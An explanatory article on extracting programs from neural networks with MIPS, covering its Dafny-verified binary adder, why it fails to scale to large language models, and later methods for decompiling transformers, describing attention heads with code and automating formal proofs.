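The network's size suggests an explanation, though Michaud and colleagues don't give one. The network has a single hidden number and an affine g, so its output is that number, rescaled and shifted. The output has to stay close enough to 0 or 1 to round to the right answer, but the network must also store how far ahead the leading number is. It can store this only in small deviations from 0 and 1, which rounding removes. The published loss of 0.004 fits this explanation, since it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09.

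If so, choosing the smallest network made this one harder to interpret. With a second hidden number, the network could have kept an ordinary tally separate from the answer. The group instead suggests letting MIPS work with floating-point variables, which can hold fractions.

Some failures don't seem to fit either description. In the task of tracking the largest number so far, the network has one hidden number and two ReLU units, and its test loss is zero. It probably stores the maximum, but MIPS may have been unable to express the rule. The larger of a and b can be written as half of a + b + |a − b|. That takes eight symbols before the halving, but the brute-force search stops at six and doesn't include division. Addition in base 3 has a similar problem, because adding two digits and the carry, then taking the remainder after division by 3, requires seven symbols.

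MIPS may have failed on the parity of the last four bits for yet another reason. Because g is affine, the hidden state has to contain the current output as well as the three most recent bits, which makes 16 possible states. MIPS would have to try about 21 trillion ways of matching these states to strings of bits, compared with 40,320 for the parity of the last three bits, which it solved.

The group say many of the failures very nearly succeeded. A larger set of operations or a better way of assigning bits might therefore solve several more tasks without any change to the networks. Solving the majority tasks would probably require different networks or a new way to represent their hidden states.

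### What the Dafny proof covers

The group verified one program, the binary adder, which they translated by hand from Python into Dafny. Their specification requires the output to equal the result of Dafny's built-in addition for ten-bit numbers. They also had to write a loop invariant, a statement that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. If the prover can confirm both, the statement also holds when the loop ends.

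The most important invariant is that the carry into a position is 1 if at least one of the two digits in the previous position was 1, unless those digits differed and the output there was 1. This is correct because two 1s always produce a carry, while a single 1 produces one only if a carry arrived from the position before, and then the output digit is 0. Dafny checked this invariant along with the others and proved that the program meets its specification.

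The proof shows that the adder works for any two ten-bit numbers, not just those in the test set. Michaud and colleagues write that it works for "any" binary numbers, but their appendix acknowledges that the code requires both lists to have exactly ten bits. The code also drops a carry out of the tenth position, so adding 1,000 and 100 gives 76, which is 1,100 minus 1,024. This counts as correct because Dafny's ten-bit addition does the same.

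There are 1,048,576 (2^20) pairs of ten-bit numbers. An ordinary computer could run the program on all of them within seconds or minutes, which would give the same assurance as the proof. A program for summing the last two numbers would have been a more convincing choice, because there are far too many possible lists of ten numbers from 0 to 99 to test them all.

The adder's formulas do allow a much more general proof. Let b_i be the carry into position i, c_i and d_i the two input digits, and a_i the output digit. At every position, the program's rules ensure that

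b_i + c_i + d_i = a_i + 2b_(i+1)

Multiply this by 2^i, the value of the position, and add up the equations for positions 0 to n − 1. Every carry between two positions appears once on each side and cancels. The first carry is zero, which leaves

C + D = A + 2^n b_n

Here C and D are the two input numbers and A is the output. The output is therefore correct for any length n, except that a final carry is lost because there is no position left for it. This short argument is not the one the group gave Dafny, but it illustrates how a person can prove something about infinitely many inputs once extraction has produced the rule as a formula.

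Most of the work on the published proof was done by hand, and the group say this work should ideally be automatic. In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge et al. tested language models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation on writing the annotations that Dafny needs, and the best model succeeded on 68% of programs.

The proof applies to the Dafny version of the program. Nobody proved that the translation from Python was faithful, though the program is short enough that a reader can compare the two versions by eye. The proof also doesn't cover the original network, which the group tested only on batches of samples, each at most a sixteenth of all possible inputs. They could have checked whether the network always agrees with the program by running it on every pair of ten-bit numbers, but they don't report doing so.

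## What the limits imply for large models

Most steps of MIPS would fail on a large language model. Some would fail because they need too much computation or because MIPS lacks a feature, and better algorithms could fix these. But there may be no short program for what a large model has learned, which would be a deeper problem because no algorithm could find one.

### How each step scales

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task. It trains five networks from scratch at each of about 40 sizes, so it may train some 200 networks before its first success. This takes little compute for an RNN with a few hundred weights, but far too much for a large language model. MIPS could skip the search and start from a finished model, but that model would not have been selected for simplicity.

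The normalizers work best when each hidden state is a linear function of the one before. Transformers look back at all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of updating a hidden state of fixed length. Michaud and colleagues point out that some large recurrent networks, called state space models, do have linear updates and can match transformers at modelling language. But designers of these models usually make the update matrix diagonal already, so the Jordan step would change little. The nonlinear layers would be as hard to read as before.

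MIPS then replaces the hidden states with bits or whole numbers. After three steps, a stream of bits can lead to at most eight hidden states. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so three tokens can form about 127 trillion sequences. Even if these sequences led to only a few tight clusters of hidden states, matching clusters to bits would soon become impossible, because MIPS tries all (2^b)! ways of assigning 2^b clusters to strings of b bits.

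| Bits | Clusters | Assignments | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | under a second |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | under a second |
| 4 | 16 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 8 months |
| 5 | 32 | 2.6 × 10^35 | 8 × 10^21 years |

Reordering the bits, or swapping 0 and 1 in any of them, gives nearly the same program, so a search that skipped these variants could cut the work by a factor of b! × 2^b. A four-bit search would then take about 15 hours, but a five-bit search would still be impractical. When the clusters form a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional equivalent, MIPS could read the bits from the clusters' positions without any search.

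The search for formulas also grows quickly with their length. MIPS tries formulas of up to six symbols. With three variables or constants to choose from, there are about 127,000 valid formulas of exactly six symbols and 1.3 million of seven, and each further symbol multiplies the number by more than ten. A formula that combines ten variables needs at least 19 symbols, and a layer of a language model combines hundreds or thousands of numbers.

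### Superposition

When the hidden states form a grid, MIPS assumes that n hidden numbers store at most n whole numbers, each along its own direction. Language models probably exceed this limit. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French) than it has dimensions, as long as few features are active at once.

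For example, two hidden numbers can hold three features if each feature has its own arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores the sum of the arrows of all active features. To read a feature, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's arrow, number by number, adds the two results and turns a negative total into zero. If only the first feature is active, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, both read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out, and the result is the same as when none are. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active at the same time.

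Neither hidden number stands for a feature here, and the normalizers can't give each of the three features its own number, because they multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix, which only turns two numbers into two other numbers. If three whole numbers share a plane along arbitrary directions, different combinations can land almost on the same point, so the integer autoencoder has no common spacing to find. The cluster search doesn't need a separate direction for each bit, which is how MIPS handled the network that stored three bits in two hidden numbers, but it is also the search whose computation grows fastest.

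*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review whose authors include Michaud and Tegmark, describes sparse dictionary learning as the most popular way to deal with superposition. This method trains a small extra network to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much longer list. The rewriting is far from exact. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rewritten from a list of 16 million directions, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The directions also describe only the activations. To write code, MIPS would need a description of how the weights compute one activation from another.

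### Transformers built for extraction

Michaud and colleagues proposed five extensions: better training and integer autoencoding, other architectures such as transformers, more data types such as floating-point numbers, larger networks, and automatic formal verification. Researchers have since made progress on the last four, using methods other than MIPS.

*Weights to Code*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, covers transformers and floating-point numbers. Its Discrete Transformer avoids superposition by giving every variable its own number, and each layer adds new variables without overwriting old ones. The attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, can only copy a value from one position. Small networks do the arithmetic, usually with two inputs each. During training, a "temperature" setting falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually turns soft mixtures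 of inputs into definite choices.

The extraction then tests whether each head always copies from a fixed number of steps back, or always copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. PySR, a symbolic regression tool, finds a formula for each small network. Substituting these descriptions backwards from the output gives a Python program.

These programs were perfect on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They failed the same three tasks as MIPS (dividing a binary number by 3, the magnetic field simulation and balanced parentheses) and reached 99% accuracy on binary addition. The comparison leaves out most of the 62 tasks, including some whose rules PySR's standard operations can't express. It also lists finding the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers as tasks MIPS solved, but neither appears in the table in *Opening the AI Black Box*. That table has only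 the maximum and minimum of all numbers so far, and MIPS failed both. A third task in the comparison, "unique_prev2", isn't in the table under that name either.

The Discrete Transformer has an advantage over the RNN in MIPS on tasks that require memory, because its earlier outputs are part of its input. To keep a running total, it only has to add the current number to the previous output, whereas the RNN has to store the total in its hidden state. In binary addition, the carry is not one of the outputs, which may be why that task was harder.

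The five additional tasks involve continuous quantities, such as a moving average, the height of a falling object and a damped oscillator. The typical error ranged from less than a millionth to about 0.009. MIPS can't attempt these tasks. However, the comparison doesn't include the majority tasks, on which MIPS failed because its networks used continuous quantities.

The raw programs are less exact than their scores suggest. For example, the published code for the parity of the last two bits, x and x', multiplies out to roughly 0.99x + 0.99x' − 2.00xx' + 0.01. Its output is always correct after rounding, and *Weights to Code* presents the simplified formula x + x' − 2xx', which is exactly correct.

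The design also gives researchers some control over which algorithm the network learns. In the spring simulation, the usual rule was y_t = y_(t-1) − y_(t-2) + x_t. When the researchers hid the last two outputs, the network learned y_t = −y_(t-3) + x_t + x_(t-1), which follows from applying the first rule twice.

This approach depends on building the network for extraction from the start. The main experiments used networks of one or two layers with two or three heads each. Combining information from many positions may require more layers as the sequence gets longer. The experiments didn't test whether a network built this way could learn language.

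### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Small transformers with a standard design can also yield programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) first translates the whole network into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. The translation is exact if layer normalization, one of the network's operations, behaves linearly. The resulting program needs a variable for every path information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A one-layer network trained to find the most frequent character in a string became 56 lines of code, and a four-layer network trained on the same task became 16,201,616 lines.

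Removing every part that made little difference to the output then reduced both programs to three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent. MIPS failed on the similar majority tasks, but its RNNs had to keep a running tally, while a transformer can look back over the whole string.

Whether a network could be turned into a program depended on how well it had learned the task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In 22 tasks the network still worked on the longer inputs, and 17 of these gave a program that matched it on at least 90% of inputs. In the other six tasks the network didn't generalize, and none gave a program. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks relied on heuristics that can't be written as a short program. The method also failed on five networks that did generalize,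 which shows that it may miss a program that exists.

### Programs for attention heads in language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) produced programs only for the attention heads of trained language models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B (about three billion parameters). For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it takes information from. They recorded these weights on simple children's stories, gave a summary of the strongest ones to a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. The 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150, or nine cents per head, so the price is no obstacle to scaling up.

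They scored each program by pairing its weights with the head's, then dividing the sum of the smaller weights in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the program gives them 1 and 0, the score is 0.9/1.1, or 82%. They then gave each head the best-fitting program from the whole collection, which was usually one written for a different head. The main text reports average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference, and has no average for Llama-3B.

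When programs replaced 25% of the heads, starting with the best fits, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across the three models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The models were tested on the same kind of stories that had been used to write the programs.

Many attention heads matter little, so a fairer test is to compare replacing heads with programs to simply deleting them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, the two methods scored nearly the same until they had removed about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. The finding that programs can replace 30–40% of heads without much harm to these scores is therefore weaker than it sounds.

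Even with a perfect score, the programs would explain only part of the model. They predict which positions a head attends to, but the original weights still determine what information the head takes from those positions and what later layers do with it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that attention patterns can mislead and that one head may do several unrelated jobs. Running the model with the programs in place partly addresses these concerns because it tests the programs' effect on the output, but it doesn't turn the rest of the computation into code.

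So far, the closest matches come from small or specially designed networks.

| Method | Network | Part turned into code | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Small RNN, chosen for simplicity | All of it | Perfect accuracy on 32 of 62 tasks |
| *Weights to Code* | Small transformer built for extraction | All of it | Perfect accuracy after rounding on 20 of 24 integer tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Small standard transformer, trained on one task | All of it, with some parts left as number tables | Same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs |
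| Hayes and colleagues | Pretrained language model | Attention patterns only | Average overlap of 61% to 79% |

An exact program makes it possible to write a proof like the one for the binary adder. An approximate program for some of a model's heads can help a person understand or edit the model, but it can't be used to guarantee how the whole model will behave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

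### Does a large model have a short program?

A language model is already a program, made up of some fairly short code and billions of weights. It is not known whether a much shorter program could do the same job. Michaud and colleagues are optimistic partly because MIPS extends symbolic regression from single formulas to programs with loops, which can in principle express any computation. But a program that does the job of a language model might still have to be very long.

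Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model has a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They think a model is more likely to contain short programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They extracted this procedure from a small transformer trained to copy strings, and other researchers had already found induction heads in real language models.

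Much of the knowledge in a language model also consists of separate facts. No formula derives the capital of France from the capital of Japan, so any program would have to store both. Such a program could still be useful, since short code with a large table can be easier to check than a network. But if only some abilities have short programs, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run code in place of the network would work only for those.

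Hayes and colleagues are more hopeful and aim for a complete description of language models in code. They found better fits in larger models and suggest that heads specialize more when a model has more of them. This would agree with Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks can turn more of their knowledge into code, but the evidence is shaky. TinyLlama has almost five times as many heads as GPT-2, so each head could be matched against more programs. Programs written for a particular head fit worse in TinyLlama (28%) than in GPT-2 (46%). The appendix also describes the scores for Llama-3B as generally moderate, in contrast to the close matches in GPT-2.

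### Asking an AI system to read the weights

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested having a second AI system reverse-engineer the first. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent report by Takehi and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the game a small network played, given the network's weights and labels for what each input represented, such as obstacles or rewards. GPT-6 Astra also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights.

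Ahmed's own experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 were less encouraging. Claude received all the weights of image-recognition networks with about 125,000 parameters as text, and had no tools. It did local arithmetic well and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. But it tended to assume that the networks had learned from well-known image datasets. When Ahmed rearranged a network's outputs, Claude still found which ones belonged together but named them incorrectly. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with remembered facts about familiar data and didn't trace the computation through the network. Most of the results come from single runs, and an AI system that could run code might do better.

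### Automating the proofs

Proof writing, which Michaud and colleagues did by hand, has become much easier to automate. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-authored, reports that language models' success rate at verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Verification is the step that remains after MIPS has produced a program and a person has written its specification.

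They also tested "vericoding", in which a language model receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof itself. These scores date from September 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a newer test, Dalek Bench, in which a model has to repair incomplete proofs in an existing Lean project without changing the specification.

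One vericoding task is to add two binary numbers of any length, which is more general than the ten-bit proof for the MIPS adder. If a language model succeeds at this, there is no need to extract the program from a network. Extraction is therefore most useful when a network has found a better algorithm than a language model would write.

Even when a model can write proofs, someone still has to specify what the code should do. Bursuc and colleagues found that trivial programs could satisfy a handful of the specifications in their own benchmark, in some cases because a person had left out part of the intended behaviour. Binary addition takes one line to specify, but nobody has a comparable specification for everything a language model should do.
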